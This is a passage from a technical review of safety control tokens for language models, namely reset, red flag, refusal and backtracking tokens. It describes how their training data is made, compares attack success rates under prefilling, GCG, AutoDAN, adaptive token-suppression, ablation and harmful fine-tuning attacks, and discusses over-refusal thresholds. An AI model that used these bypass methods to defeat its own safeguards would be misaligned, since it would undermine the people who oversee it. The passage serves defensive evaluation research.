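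*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trains a separate model, the Streaming Content Monitor, to judge every new token while another model writes the answer. Its training data contains 29,000 prompts and responses with labels for individual tokens. The monitor can stop harmful text sooner than a check every 200 tokens, but it also ends the answer instead of repairing it.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes StreamGuard, a monitor that reads a partial answer and estimates how harmful the likely continuations are, so that it can act before the harm appears. The researchers trained it to predict the harmfulness of several continuations generated from each partial answer. On checks of streamed output, the 8-billion-parameter version scored an F1 of 81.9 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for a strict setting of Qwen3Guard, another streaming monitor.

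A good forecast reduces the need for a buffer, because the software can stop the model before it writes anything harmful. But the software may also stop an answer that would have stayed harmless. With partial backtracking, the model has to write the harmful text before it can remove it. An operator could combine forecasting with partial backtracking by enlarging the buffer only when the forecast shows a high risk of harm. This would keep most answers fast, though the published work doesn't test it.

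### Putting a violation into a good answer

RLBF also changes how the training data is made. For BSAFE, one model generated the question, answer, violation and correction together, so the text was only as good as that model's writing at a high temperature. The newer method, BSAFE+, starts with a good answer and inserts a violation into it.

The researchers cut a good answer into a beginning $a_1$ and a remainder $a_2$. A language model then continues $a_1$ with harmful text $h$. Its instructions are to match the style of the answer, to be subtle and to reach the harm quickly, probably within the next sentence. It also has to mark where the harm starts and assign it to one or more of 18 categories, which range from hate speech to finance. The training example is the sequence

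$$a_1,\quad h,\quad \text{category},\quad |h|,\quad a_2$$

where $|h|$ is the number of tokens to delete. The right continuation is already known, because it is the rest of the original answer. The right number is known too, since software can count the inserted tokens. Nobody has to ask a model for a correction and hope that the result fits.

In one example from the prompt, an answer describes a new vaccine as thoroughly tested. The inserted text begins with the harmless words "There also are" and goes on to raise doubts about safety and long-term health problems. Only the rest counts as harmful, but the deletion has to include the opening words too, or the original answer would resume mid-sentence.

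The prompt tells the model to decline if the question is only about code or mathematics. This makes sense for mathematics, where a harmful remark would look out of place. But it excludes an offensive comment in a page of code, the case Sel and colleagues used to argue for partial backtracking. A BSAFE+ model might still handle that case, but it wouldn't learn to do so directly from these examples.

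The supervised stage used 300,000 examples. On the same data, models that used a number complied with harmful requests somewhat less often than models that used BSAFE's copy, so the shorter command seems to improve safety as well as speed. The researchers suggest that it is easier to learn. This is surprising because language models are usually better at copying than counting. One possible reason is that a model using the copy has to repeat the harmful text before moving on, and may then fail to abandon it completely.

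### The critic and the four rewards

Another model wrote the harmful text in the BSAFE+ examples, as in the reset data, so a model trained on them may learn to delete inserted text and still miss its own mistakes. The reinforcement learning stage addresses this by having the model write its own answers and scoring what it does.

The scores depend on a critic, a language model prompted to make the smallest edit that removes the harm. If the answer is fine, the critic writes "No". Otherwise, it marks the violation and supplies a replacement. In one example, an answer says that users can usually throw old batteries in the regular trash, and the critic changes this to advice about recycling programs. Because the critic marks a specific stretch of text, the training software can compare the model's deletion with the one needed.

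The critic is also prompted to fix very poor answers, such as a refusal of a normal question, which should discourage the model from refusing everything to be safe. But another example changes "She often collaborates" to "They often collaborate" in a description of a nurse. A model that trains with this critic therefore learns its editorial preferences as well as its judgment of danger, and an operator who wanted only the judgment of danger would need a different prompt.

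The reward takes four values:

- **+1** rewards safe output, including output that the model has made safe by a successful deletion. It encourages the model to finish with a clean answer.
- **−1**, the largest penalty, makes sense for harm that the model leaves in place. It encourages the model to correct a violation instead of carrying on.
- **−0.5 and −0.2** are milder, which suits errors in the use of the command, such as deleting the wrong amount or deleting text that was fine. They encourage accurate and sparing deletion while keeping a clumsy attempt better than none.

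The balance between these values determines how sure the model has to be before it deletes something. Let $q$ be the probability that the latest stretch is harmful, and let $c$ be the penalty for a needless deletion. If a correct deletion and an untouched clean answer both earn +1, deleting has the higher expected reward when

$$q - c(1-q) > (1-q) - q, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{1+c}{3+c}$$

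With a penalty of $c = 0.2$ for a needless deletion, the model should delete once the probability of harm exceeds 37.5%. With $c = 0.5$, the threshold is about 43%, so the choice between the two penalties makes little difference. Both slightly favour caution, since a penalty of 1 would raise the threshold to 50%.

If a corrected answer gets the same reward as one that was clean from the start, training does little to discourage the initial mistake. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning teaches the model both to avoid mistakes and to correct them, but their test is mostly evidence of correction. When they blocked the backtracking tokens, the rate of harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% of a model trained without the backtracking rewards. The model wasn't trained with the tokens blocked, so the test may exaggerate its dependence on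 them. Slightly lowering the reward for corrected answers would be an easy way to encourage better first drafts.

The method still worked with a weaker critic. The researchers repeated the training with Llama 3 8B, which was right 82.0% of the time on their validation set. The resulting models gave harmful answers to 2% to 4% of ordinary harmful requests, compared with 1% to 2% for models trained with the better critic and 14% to 17% for BSAFE+ alone. When an attacker planted harmful text in the middle of an answer, the choice of critic made no clear difference.

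This is good evidence that a critic can miss some harm without ruining the training. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a critic that flags harmless text. Such a critic would teach the model to delete text needlessly, which a count of harmful answers wouldn't show. A fair test would also compare how often models trained with each critic edit ordinary answers.

Training each model took about 800 GPU hours on A100s, with 250 for supervised training and 550 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning loss included a supervised term with a weight of 0.1, which should help the model retain what it learned from the examples.

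### Whether the models still write well

Sel and colleagues reported that BSAFE did not reduce a model's general ability, and the differences in scores were small enough that they could easily be chance. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B scored 66.6% with BSAFE and 66.4% without it, and Llama 3 8B scored 63.4% with it and 63.1% without. On MATH, Gemma stayed at 35.4% with BSAFE, while Llama fell from 49.8% to 49.3%.

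The later paper's results are less favourable to BSAFE. In direct comparisons of chat answers, a model trained on BSAFE's data won only 28.2% of the time against a standard model, or about two wins for every five losses if there were no ties. A model trained on BSAFE+ data came out near even. The poor result for BSAFE deserves some weight because it comes largely from BSAFE's developers, although they were also promoting a newer method.

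Both results can be true, because GSM8K and MATH check whether a model reaches the right final answer, which it can do in clumsy prose. The BSAFE training data also included the training problems from both, so a loss was least likely to show on these two tests. A chat comparison covers everything a reader notices, including grammar, tone and needless corrections.

The data are the most likely cause. BSAFE's loss trains the model to imitate the text after each correction, which a model generated at a high temperature from imperfect examples. In BSAFE+, the text after the correction is the rest of a good answer. But the two datasets also differ in other ways, including the source of the questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

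RLBF models also did as well as standard ones on four benchmarks scored by the percentage of correct answers. One of these, BBH, tests reasoning on varied problems.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard | BSAFE+ | RLBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gemma 2 9B | 70.6 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 8B | 66.3 | 66.7 | 66.6 |
| BBH | Gemma 2 9B | 67.4 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| BBH | Llama 3 8B | 64.1 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
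| GSM8K | Gemma 2 9B | 66.4 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 63.1 | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| MATH | Gemma 2 9B | 35.4 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 49.8 | 49.6 | 49.9 |

No score differs from the standard model's by more than half a point. The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, so it is unknown how much the scores vary between training runs. Even so, these scores make a serious loss of knowledge or reasoning unlikely. They are weaker evidence about everyday writing, because BSAFE also passed tests of this kind but did badly in chat. For BSAFE+, the near-even chat result supplies the missing evidence. For RLBF, the most useful further check would be to count how often the model deletes something from an ordinary, harmless answer, and to have readers judge whether the replacement was better.

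## How well the tokens hold up under attack

Researchers have tested most control token designs against attackers who try to get harmful text out of the model. The tokens hold up well when the attacker writes part of the model's answer, but less well against some attacks that disguise the request. An attacker who can change the model's internal numerical values can sometimes disable the tokens.

### What the operator has to control

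Zhang and colleagues, who developed the reset token, assume the attacker knows the model's weights, the method and the token. But the attacker's prompts have to go through the operator's service, where the reset token is privileged, so the attacker can't type or suppress it. These assumptions are realistic because some companies publish a model's weights and presumably also use a version of that model in their own products, so an attacker can study the published copy and then attack the product. Sel and colleagues make the same assumptions for BSAFE.

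The red flag token is meant to defend against weaker attackers, who can't see the model's weights. Xhonneux and colleagues assume these attackers can write the start of the answer, see the probabilities of ordinary tokens, or fine-tune the model through the operator's service.

Most of this protection disappears when users run the weights themselves. They can read the text before a reset token, ignore a red flag, or set any control token's probability to zero. The model's ordinary tendency to refuse remains, but it protected the RLBF model poorly when the researchers blocked that model's backtracking tokens. Further training on harmful examples can remove this tendency too.

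### The kinds of attack

- **Prefilling:** the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.
- **Middle filling:** the attacker places harmful text after a harmless stretch of the answer.
- **GCG (greedy coordinate gradient):** a program searches for a string, usually gibberish, that makes the model more likely to comply when it follows the request.
- **AutoDAN:** a language model varies hand-written jailbreak prompts, which produces long attacks in readable prose.
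- **Adaptive attack:** the attacker targets a particular defense, for example by looking for text that also keeps the reset token unlikely.
- **Repeated sampling:** the attacker asks the same question many times and keeps the worst answer.
- **Decoding attack:** the attacker changes settings such as temperature.
- **Continuous attack:** the attacker feeds the network specially tuned numbers in place of words.
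- **Ablation:** the attacker removes the internal direction that the model relies on to refuse.
- **Harmful fine-tuning:** the attacker trains the model on harmful examples.

### Reset tokens

Zhang and colleagues compared their reset models, after both training stages, with baselines trained on the same data. They ran AutoDAN and GCG on a random sample of 200 prompts because these attacks take a lot of computation. They gave the adaptive attack up to an hour of computation per prompt, about four times the usual amount for GCG.

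| Attack | Gemma baseline | Gemma with reset token | Gemma reset rate | Llama baseline | Llama with reset token | Llama reset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Adaptive | 82.0% | 27.5% | 34.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |

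The reset token lowered the attack success rate in every case, and by more than half in all but one. It worked best against prefilling, the attack most like its training, in which the model learned to reset after harmful openings from another source. AutoDAN was the most successful attack on both reset models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its long prompts are unlike anything the models saw in training.

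Gemma rarely reset under AutoDAN, which explains most of its poor result. Llama did reset on 84.5% of the prompts, but 37.0% of the attacks still succeeded. Only 15.5% of its answers had no reset, so at least 21.5% of the prompts must have led to a reset followed by another harmful answer. That is about a quarter of Llama's resets under this attack, although answers after a reset were almost always safe on ordinary harmful requests. A reset removes the harmful answer from the output but leaves the jailbreak prompt in the input, where it can work again.

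An operator could prevent this by returning a stock refusal after every reset, an option that Zhang and colleagues mention. AutoDAN's success rate against Llama would then be at most 15.5%. The refusals would protect Gemma much less, because it didn't reset on 76.5% of the prompts. They should rarely interfere with harmless tasks, since the models almost never reset on those.

The adaptive attack suppressed the token, cutting Llama's reset rate from 69.0% under GCG to 36.5%. But Llama's attack success rate rose only from 16.5% to 21.0%, and Gemma's fell. At least 42.5% of the prompts got a safe answer from Llama without any reset. The search had to both draw out harmful text and keep the token unlikely, and it seems to have often failed at the first task. That is encouraging, but it may reflect the limits of this search method as much as the strength of the defense. AutoDAN beat the adaptive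 attack on both models without targeting the token, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version of AutoDAN that does. Since attackers can choose their method, AutoDAN's success rates of 60% on Gemma and 37% on Llama are a better guide to the worst case than the adaptive attack's 27.5% and 21%.

The adaptive attack also depends on how the software picks tokens. It tries to keep the reset token's probability below about 0.7% at every step, which practically rules out a reset if the software always takes the most likely token. If the software draws tokens at random, the chance of at least one reset in a 200-token answer is still

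$$1 - (1 - 0.0067)^{200} \approx 74\%$$

An operator who monitored the probability could also catch the attack by setting a low threshold. A stronger attack would aim for a lower probability, but that would make the search harder.

Models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone were much less robust. The token cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 53.3% to 22.7% for Gemma and from 85.6% to 25.2% for Llama, but under the other attacks the models reset at most 7% of the time. The adaptive attack worked slightly better on these models than on their baselines.

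### Ten tries instead of one

An attacker may be able to get harmful answers without a clever prompt, just by changing how the model samples its answers. When Zhang and colleagues sampled one answer at a temperature of 1 instead of taking the most likely tokens, the baselines' rate of harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests rose to 25.2% for Gemma and 14.4% for Llama. The reset models' rates rose only to 7.6% and 2.8%. Even when the baselines answered twice and the software kept the safer answer, they were less safe than the reset models answering once.

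With ten tries per prompt, the baseline Gemma gave at least one harmful answer to more than 80% of the prompts, compared with 39% for the reset model. For Llama, the rates were 66% and 16%. Llama's baseline was about five times as likely as the reset model to give a harmful answer on one try, but only about four times as likely over ten. These figures don't clearly support Zhang and colleagues' description of the reset models as asymptotically safer, meaning that their advantage lasts as the number of tries grows. Any prompt with some fixed chance of a harmful answer will eventually produce one, so an operator would also need to limit repeated attempts.

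### Red flag tokens

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their three models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. They counted a defense as successful if GPT-4o judged that the model had refused, or if the flag's probability passed a threshold chosen for that model. By this measure, the red flag models stopped nearly all prefilling and sampling attacks. The flag's probability passed the threshold in many cases where the model didn't refuse.

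In the prefilling test, the software could read the flag's probability during both the attacker's opening words and the model's continuation. This is fair because an operator could do the same. But those openings were short statements of agreement to a harmful request, which should be easier to recognize than harm that develops gradually.

The sampling test drew up to 16 answers per request and stopped when a HarmBench classifier judged that the model had complied. It therefore seems to measure whether the flag catches one harmful answer, but a real attacker would try again after a block. If the flag independently catches each harmful answer with 99% probability, the chance that at least one of 16 harmful answers gets through is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%.

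The flag was less reliable against attacks on the network's internal values. Ablating the refusal direction stopped the flag from working in Mistral and Phi-3.5, but not in Llama. The continuous attack got coherent harmful answers past the flag in Mistral, while Llama's text under that attack was often too incoherent to interpret. Xhonneux and colleagues treat these as stress tests, since anyone with that much access can ignore the flag anyway. The flag's training examples came from models under the same kind of attack as the ablation test, so unfamiliar text is unlikely to explain the failures in Mistral and Phi-3.5. Removing the refusal direction probably also damaged whatever the flag relies on in those two models.

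None of these attacks tried to suppress the flag. Xhonneux and colleagues left out GCG because it couldn't break the original Llama 3.2 3B, but an attack could target the flag directly, as the adaptive attack did with the reset token. The near-complete defense therefore applies only to attacks that don't target the flag.

### A flag fixed at the first position

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a version in which the flag could appear only at the start of the answer, to test whether letting it appear anywhere helps. This version did slightly worse against continuous attacks and about equally well against the others, including prefilling.

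Prefilling replaces the start of the answer, but the operator's software can compute the flag's probability from the request alone, before it reads the opening the attacker supplies. An operator could protect a refusal token in the same way, by checking its probability first and ignoring that opening.

Xhonneux and colleagues say their experiments show that a token at the start is much less efficient at detecting harm, but this is true only of their fine-tuning test. The fixed flag also differs from a refusal token because it came before harmful answers in its training data, not before refusals. Jain and colleagues did not test refusal tokens against attackers. The closest evidence is the low refusal rate that Alagharu and colleagues found on harmful prompts with adversarial wording. Their model had learned mostly from other kinds of refusal, so the result is weak evidence of how a refusal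 token would perform with better safety data.

### Harmful text in the middle of an answer

Sel and colleagues tested BSAFE with prefilled answers that contained harmful text, using 100 examples of their own and 300 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. Across four Gemma and Llama models, attacks succeeded 5% to 9% of the time with BSAFE and 52% to 77% of the time with the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. They used Gemini 2.0 to judge the answers and counted any harmful information as a successful attack, even if the model then refused to continue.

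Sel and colleagues also compared BSAFE with what they call resetting, using 100 examples of their own that resemble BSAFE's training data. With Gemma 2 9B, attacks succeeded 9% of the time against BSAFE and 45% against resetting. However, the 45% is not a result for the reset token of Zhang and colleagues. Sel and colleagues identify the method they tested as the one from Qi and colleagues, which trains a model to break off a harmful answer with a refusal. That method has no reset token, so the software gets no signal to delete the harmful opening. The judge may therefore have counted that opening against the model even when the model stopped immediately.

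*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, a later paper by most of the same team, tests more attacks. Its middle-filling test adds harmful text to answers to prompts taken from LMSYS, a source of chatbot conversations. One comparison method, Circuit Breakers, interrupts harmful output by controlling the network's internal representations, but the resulting text tends to be incoherent.

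| Attack | Test set | Standard model | Circuit Breakers | BSAFE+ | RLBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle filling | LMSYS | 68–81% | 13–18% | 3–6% | 3–7% |
| GCG | AdvBench | 65.6% | 10.7% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| GCG | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 13.4% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| Decoding | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Decoding | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 12.4% | 5.0% | 3.7% |

Reinforcement learning added no measurable protection against middle filling. Averaged over the five models, BSAFE+ and RLBF both had an attack success rate of 4.6%. This makes sense because BSAFE+ training already includes inserted harmful text, while reinforcement learning mainly helps with the model's own mistakes. The advantage of reinforcement learning under the other attacks is small. On HEx-PHI, it is about four answers out of 300 for each attack, which could easily be chance.

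The ability to backtrack at any point reduced harmful answers to direct harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers was 1% with the full method and 7% when the researchers blocked backtracking only in the middle of an answer.

The RLBF researchers also tried Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack, modified to suppress backtracking tokens. RLBF's attack success rates stayed at 4.7% on AdvBench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI. The search probably failed to suppress the tokens, perhaps because each category of violation has its own token. Blocking the tokens outright had made the model much less safe on direct requests, so an attack that really suppressed them should probably have succeeded more often. Measuring how often the model backtracked under attack would show whether this explanation is right. A better search might still succeed, so the low rates are not strong evidence of robustness.

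### Attacks through fine-tuning

Some operators let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. An attacker can use this service to train away the model's safety behaviour, including its use of control tokens, even though the operator still controls the weights and the software.

Xhonneux and colleagues respond to fine-tuning attacks by reapplying the safety training afterward. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on about 100 harmful examples, as an attacker would, and then added the red flag LoRA adapter to the attacked model, which regained much of its ability to flag harmful answers. The version with the fixed flag did considerably worse, and adding its adapter several times didn't help. An adapter from the rival method CAT also restored some safety and worked well in combination with the red flag adapter. Catching more harmful answers still meant flagging more harmless ones.

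Sel and colleagues instead change the fine-tuning itself. Before each token of the customer's data, the software checks how much probability the original BSAFE model gives to all its backtracking tokens together. Call this total $b_t$. If it is above 1%, the original model suspects harm, and the software trains on the backtracking tokens instead of the customer's next token:

$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} -\sum_{p} \pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(p \mid x, y_{<t}) & \text{if } b_t > 0.01 \\[4pt] -\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

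Here $p$ runs over the backtracking tokens, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original BSAFE model. The comparison is with an earlier method from Qi and colleagues, which restricts changes in only the first few tokens of an answer. Both versions started from Gemma 2 9B with BSAFE and were trained on 100 harmful examples.

| Test set | Attack after fine-tuning | First tokens protected | Backtracking tokens protected |
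|---|---|---|---|
| Their own examples | none | 0% | 0% |
| Their own examples | prefilling | 28% | 12% |
| HEx-PHI | none | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| HEx-PHI | prefilling | 80.3% | 7.7% |

Protecting the first tokens of a response stops working when the attacker writes those tokens, as in a prefilling attack. After harmful fine-tuning with the backtracking tokens protected, the success rate of prefilling attacks on HEx-PHI was only slightly above the 5.7% measured before fine-tuning, so BSAFE kept nearly all of its protection.

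The formula can push the model away from the original, although Sel and colleagues describe the method as limiting how far it moves. When $b_t$ is above 1%, the loss is lowest if the new model gives the backtracking tokens all of the probability, even if the original gave them only 2%. Training could therefore make the model backtrack more often, which would help in this test but could also cause needless corrections. A fair test would be to fine-tune the model on a harmless customer's data and count how often it then edits good answers.

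### Tests by other teams

Jiang and Pan (2025) report in *MetaDefense* that earlier defenses, including the reset token, work against direct requests but remain vulnerable to harmful requests disguised in ways that weren't covered in safety training. They were presenting a rival method, so they had a reason to look for such weaknesses, but the finding agrees with the AutoDAN results.

Their own method uses ordinary words instead of a control token. The software asks the model whether the request is harmful, then asks again about the partial answer at intervals. After harmful fine-tuning, a Llama 2 model with only the check on the request gave harmful output in 1.4% to 7.5% of cases, depending on the disguise. With only the checks during the answer, the rate was 10.4% to 32.8%. When one of these later checks finds harm, the software stops the answer but leaves the text so far in place, so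 harmful text that a reset would discard still counts against the method. The higher rate therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea behind the reset token, that harm is easier to recognize after the model has begun to write it.

Peng and colleagues tested the reset token on a Llama reasoning model. Compared with plain reinforcement learning, it improved results on some jailbreaks but made the model substantially less safe under prefilling on StrongREJECT. Prefilling was the attack the token had handled best in its original tests. One possible reason for the drop in safety is that a reasoning model's harmful opening is a train of thought, unlike the chat answers in the original reset data. Two of the reset token's developers took part in the study, so it was not fully independent, though by then they were promoting a newer method.

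The source and length of the harmful opening also matter. In *Self-ReSET*, which uses no reset token, Zhang and colleagues made reasoning models continue from their own unsafe reasoning. Their best Llama model answered safely 82.1% of the time after the shortest openings and 63.4% after the full unsafe reasoning. With Peng and colleagues' method, the rate fell from 72.4% to 40.7%. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues also found that existing defenses weakened as the harmful opening got longer. The prefilling tests of reset and red flag tokens used openings from other sources, so these tokens could be less effective against a long harmful passage in the model's own style.

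### Why the rates can't be ranked

The main studies differ in nearly everything that affects an attack success rate.

| Study | Models | Attacks | Judge | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset token, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, trained from base versions | prefilling, AutoDAN, GCG, adaptive | Llama Guard 2 for the main safety test; none named for the attacks | the returned answer is unsafe |
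| Red flag token, Xhonneux and colleagues | chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5 | prefilling, sampling, continuous, ablation | GPT-4o for refusals, with a threshold for the flag | the model doesn't refuse and the flag stays below the threshold |
| BSAFE, Sel and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B) and Llama 3 (1B, 3B) | prefilling with harmful text | Gemini 2.0 | the answer contains any harmful information, even if a refusal follows |
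| BSAFE+ and RLBF, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* | Gemma 2 and Llama 3, up to 9B; none named for GCG and decoding | middle filling, GCG, decoding, adaptive | none named in the main text | the model produces harmful content |

Different definitions of a successful attack can reverse a result. Suppose a model writes a harmful answer and the flag's probability passes the threshold halfway through. Xhonneux and colleagues count this as a successful defense because the operator can withhold the answer, but the BSAFE judge would label the same text a successful attack. A model that refused every request would do very well on all of these measures, so an attack success rate means little without the matching over-refusal rate.

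*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used methods of judging attacks, using the same judge model for each method that needs one. It concludes that the methods define success differently, and that results are hard to compare across papers because each method is usually validated separately.

GCG's success rates of 16.5% to 32.0% against reset tokens and 4.3% to 4.7% against RLBF aren't directly comparable, because the studies trained different kinds of models. Zhang and colleagues started from base models and added a small amount of safety data, while the RLBF researchers started from instruction-tuned models. The prompts also differed, and the judges may have differed too. In the RLBF tests, the standard model's rate was 65.6% on one set of requests and 36.5% on another, so the choice of requests alone can change the result by almost 30 points.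 Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems. They support the claims that the reset token improves on the same training without it, and that BSAFE+ and RLBF resist the tested attacks at least as well as Circuit Breakers. They don't show whether a reset token is safer than a red flag or partial backtracking.

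## False alarms, over-refusal and adjustment at inference time

A control token that appears too readily can block or slow down harmless requests, and attack tests don't measure this. The model assigns each token a probability, so the operator can change how readily the system acts on a control token at inference time (while the trained model is answering requests).

### Three kinds of mistake

Over-refusal is the most obvious mistake, because the user asks for something harmless and gets no answer. The effect of flagging harmless text depends on the operator's software. If the software withholds every flagged answer, a false flag is as bad as a refusal. If it sends flagged answers to a second check, the user may notice only a short delay. A needless reset discards harmless text, but the only harm is a delay if the model then writes an equally good answer. The model might refuse instead,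 because it learned to reset from examples in which the reset token was followed by a safe answer to a harmful request.

The three main studies measured different mistakes.

| Token | What the researchers counted on harmless requests |
|---|---|
| Refusal token, Jain and colleagues | refusals of 379 contrast queries and of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest |
| Red flag token, Xhonneux and colleagues | refusals and flags together on 159 harmless prompts, after a fine-tuning attack |
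| Reset token, Zhang and colleagues | resets on everyday prompts, and helpfulness on MT-Bench |

MT-Bench consists of everyday tasks that give a model little reason to refuse, and the preprint of the reset paper has no over-refusal test. This gap matters because the reset token seems to respond to the request at least as much as to the text. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Llama is asked for a manifesto that calls for violence, writes "Sure," and resets at once. The reset was useful there, but the deleted word was harmless, so a harmless request that sounds violent might also trigger a reset. Running the reset models on the safe XSTest prompts and counting both resets and final refusals would test this with little effort.

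### Thresholds and logit bias

With a threshold $T$, the software treats a token as emitted whenever its probability $p$ is above $T$. With a logit bias $b$, it adds $b$ to the token's logit before the softmax, which changes the probability to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^b}{1 - p + p\,e^b}$$

A bias of $b$ multiplies the token's odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^b$. A bias of +4 multiplies them by about 55, which raises a probability of 0.02 to about 0.53. A bias of −5 divides them by about 148, which lowers a probability of 0.90 to about 0.06.

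The two methods treat borderline requests differently. If the software draws tokens at random, a model with a bias of +4 refuses a request with an original refusal probability of 0.02 about half the time. With a threshold of 0.1, it never refuses that request and always refuses one with a probability of 0.15. The difference disappears if the software always takes the most likely token and only two tokens are in competition. A bias then has the same effect as a threshold of

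$$T = \frac{1}{1 + e^b}$$

By this formula, a bias of +4 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.018, and a bias of about +2.2 corresponds to a threshold of 0.1.

The best threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Let $c_r$ be the cost of refusing a request that the model should answer, and $c_a$ the cost of answering one that it should refuse. If $p$ is the probability that the model should refuse, refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_r$ and answering has an expected cost of $p\,c_a$. Refusing is therefore better when

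$$p > \frac{c_r}{c_r + c_a}$$

If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold should be 0.1. An operator could use a lower threshold for requests that might lead to deaths, as William_S suggested.

### Hundreds of chances to be wrong

A refusal token can appear by mistake only once per answer, but a red flag or reset token can do so at every position, so false alarms become more likely as answers get longer. If errors were independent and had a 1% chance of occurring at each position, 99% of harmless 500-token answers would contain a false alarm. To keep that figure at 1%, the error rate per position would have to be about 1 in 50,000.

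An error rate of 1% per position would affect only 1% of answers if the token behaved identically at every position of an answer, but it could affect 99% of long answers if positions were independent. The true figure lies somewhere in between, because neighbouring positions have nearly the same text before them. The rate per position is therefore of little use to an operator, who needs to know how many whole answers the software would stop. Xhonneux and colleagues measure errors per answer by taking the highest flag probability in each one. The test answers should also be as long as real ones, because a threshold chosen on short answers may flag too many long ones.

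One way to reduce false alarms is to require two high readings in a row, as the classifier in *Self-ReSET* does. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a false high reading, this would cut the share of harmless 500-token answers that are flagged from 99% to about 5%. The actual improvement would probably be smaller, because an error at one token makes an error at the next more likely.

False alarms also matter more when harm is rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and the software flags 95% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million answers, it flags 950 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, like the one for the red flag token, 99% of the software's flags would be correct.

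### Adjusting one category at a time

Jain and colleagues tried thresholds on their Llama-3 model with five refusal tokens, one per category. They applied the thresholds to the humanizing and indeterminate categories, which their models refused least reliably. For each request, the software finds the most probable refusal token. If that token belongs to one of those two categories and its probability is above 0.1, the software emits it. Otherwise, the software emits the most probable token overall, which may be the respond token.

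The table compares this with a threshold of 0.1 on a single refusal token. Each rate is the share of requests that the model refused, and only the contrast rate should be low.

| Requests | Category tokens, default | Category tokens, threshold on two | Single token, default | Single token, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | 85.2% | 90.1% | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| Indeterminate | 85.6% | 93.6% | 85.8% | 88.5% |
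| Incomplete | 88.8% | 90.1% | 90.7% | 95.0% |
| Safety | 99.2% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Unsupported | 85.4% | 89.2% | 90.4% | 94.8% |
| Contrast | 11.6% | 11.9% | 13.3% | 22.8% |
| F1 | 0.935 | 0.946 | 0.940 | 0.938 |

With category tokens, the model refused more of the requests it should refuse and only about one more of the 379 contrast queries. With the single token, it refused about 36 more contrast queries, which raised the rate to 1.7 times that model's default. Jain and colleagues describe this as a doubling, which is true only in comparison with the category model.

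The F1 score fell by only 0.002 despite those 36 mistakes, because most of the test queries call for a refusal and the lower threshold also caught more of them. In ordinary use most requests are harmless, so an operator who chose a threshold by F1 on this test set could easily make the model too strict. It would be safer to set a limit on false refusals first and then find the threshold that catches the most harmful requests within that limit.

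Jain and colleagues chose their thresholds by running the model once on each query and using the token it produced as the label, instead of generating and judging full answers. This lets an operator test many settings quickly. But they tuned the thresholds on the evaluation queries, so the improvement from 0.935 to 0.946 is probably somewhat optimistic. The best threshold was also the lowest they tried, so an even lower one might have scored higher.

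By default, the software draws the first token at random. The threshold scheme doesn't, and this difference, rather than stricter categories, may account for part of the gain. Refusals of unsupported requests rose by almost four points, although that category had no threshold of its own. Some of those requests may have triggered one of the two adjusted tokens, but ending the random draw could also explain the rise.

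Another experiment supports the second explanation. Jain and colleagues had the software refuse whenever the five refusal probabilities added up to more than a threshold. The best threshold, 0.6, raised F1 from 0.938 to 0.946. A threshold above 0.5 doesn't favor refusal, so the gain probably came mostly from removing the randomness of sampling the first token. An operator might therefore get much of the benefit by always taking the most probable first token. Adding a bias of +4 to the humanizing and indeterminate tokens raised F1 to 0.943, so refusing more often in those categories seems to help too.

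Before any adjustment, the token's effect on over-refusal varies between models. Adding a single refusal token lowered refusals of contrast queries from 19.1% to 11.4% in Llama 3.1 but raised them from 12.1% to 14.5% in Mistral. The increase in Mistral is only about nine replies, but an operator still can't assume the token will reduce over-refusal in a new model.

### Switching tokens off

Jain and colleagues also prevented the models from emitting any refusal tokens and tested them on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones.

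| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without tokens | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Single refusal token | 16.4% | 90.5% |
| Single refusal token, switched off | 5.6% | 63.5% |
| Category tokens | 12.0% | 88.5% |
| Category tokens, switched off | 6.8% | 72.5% |

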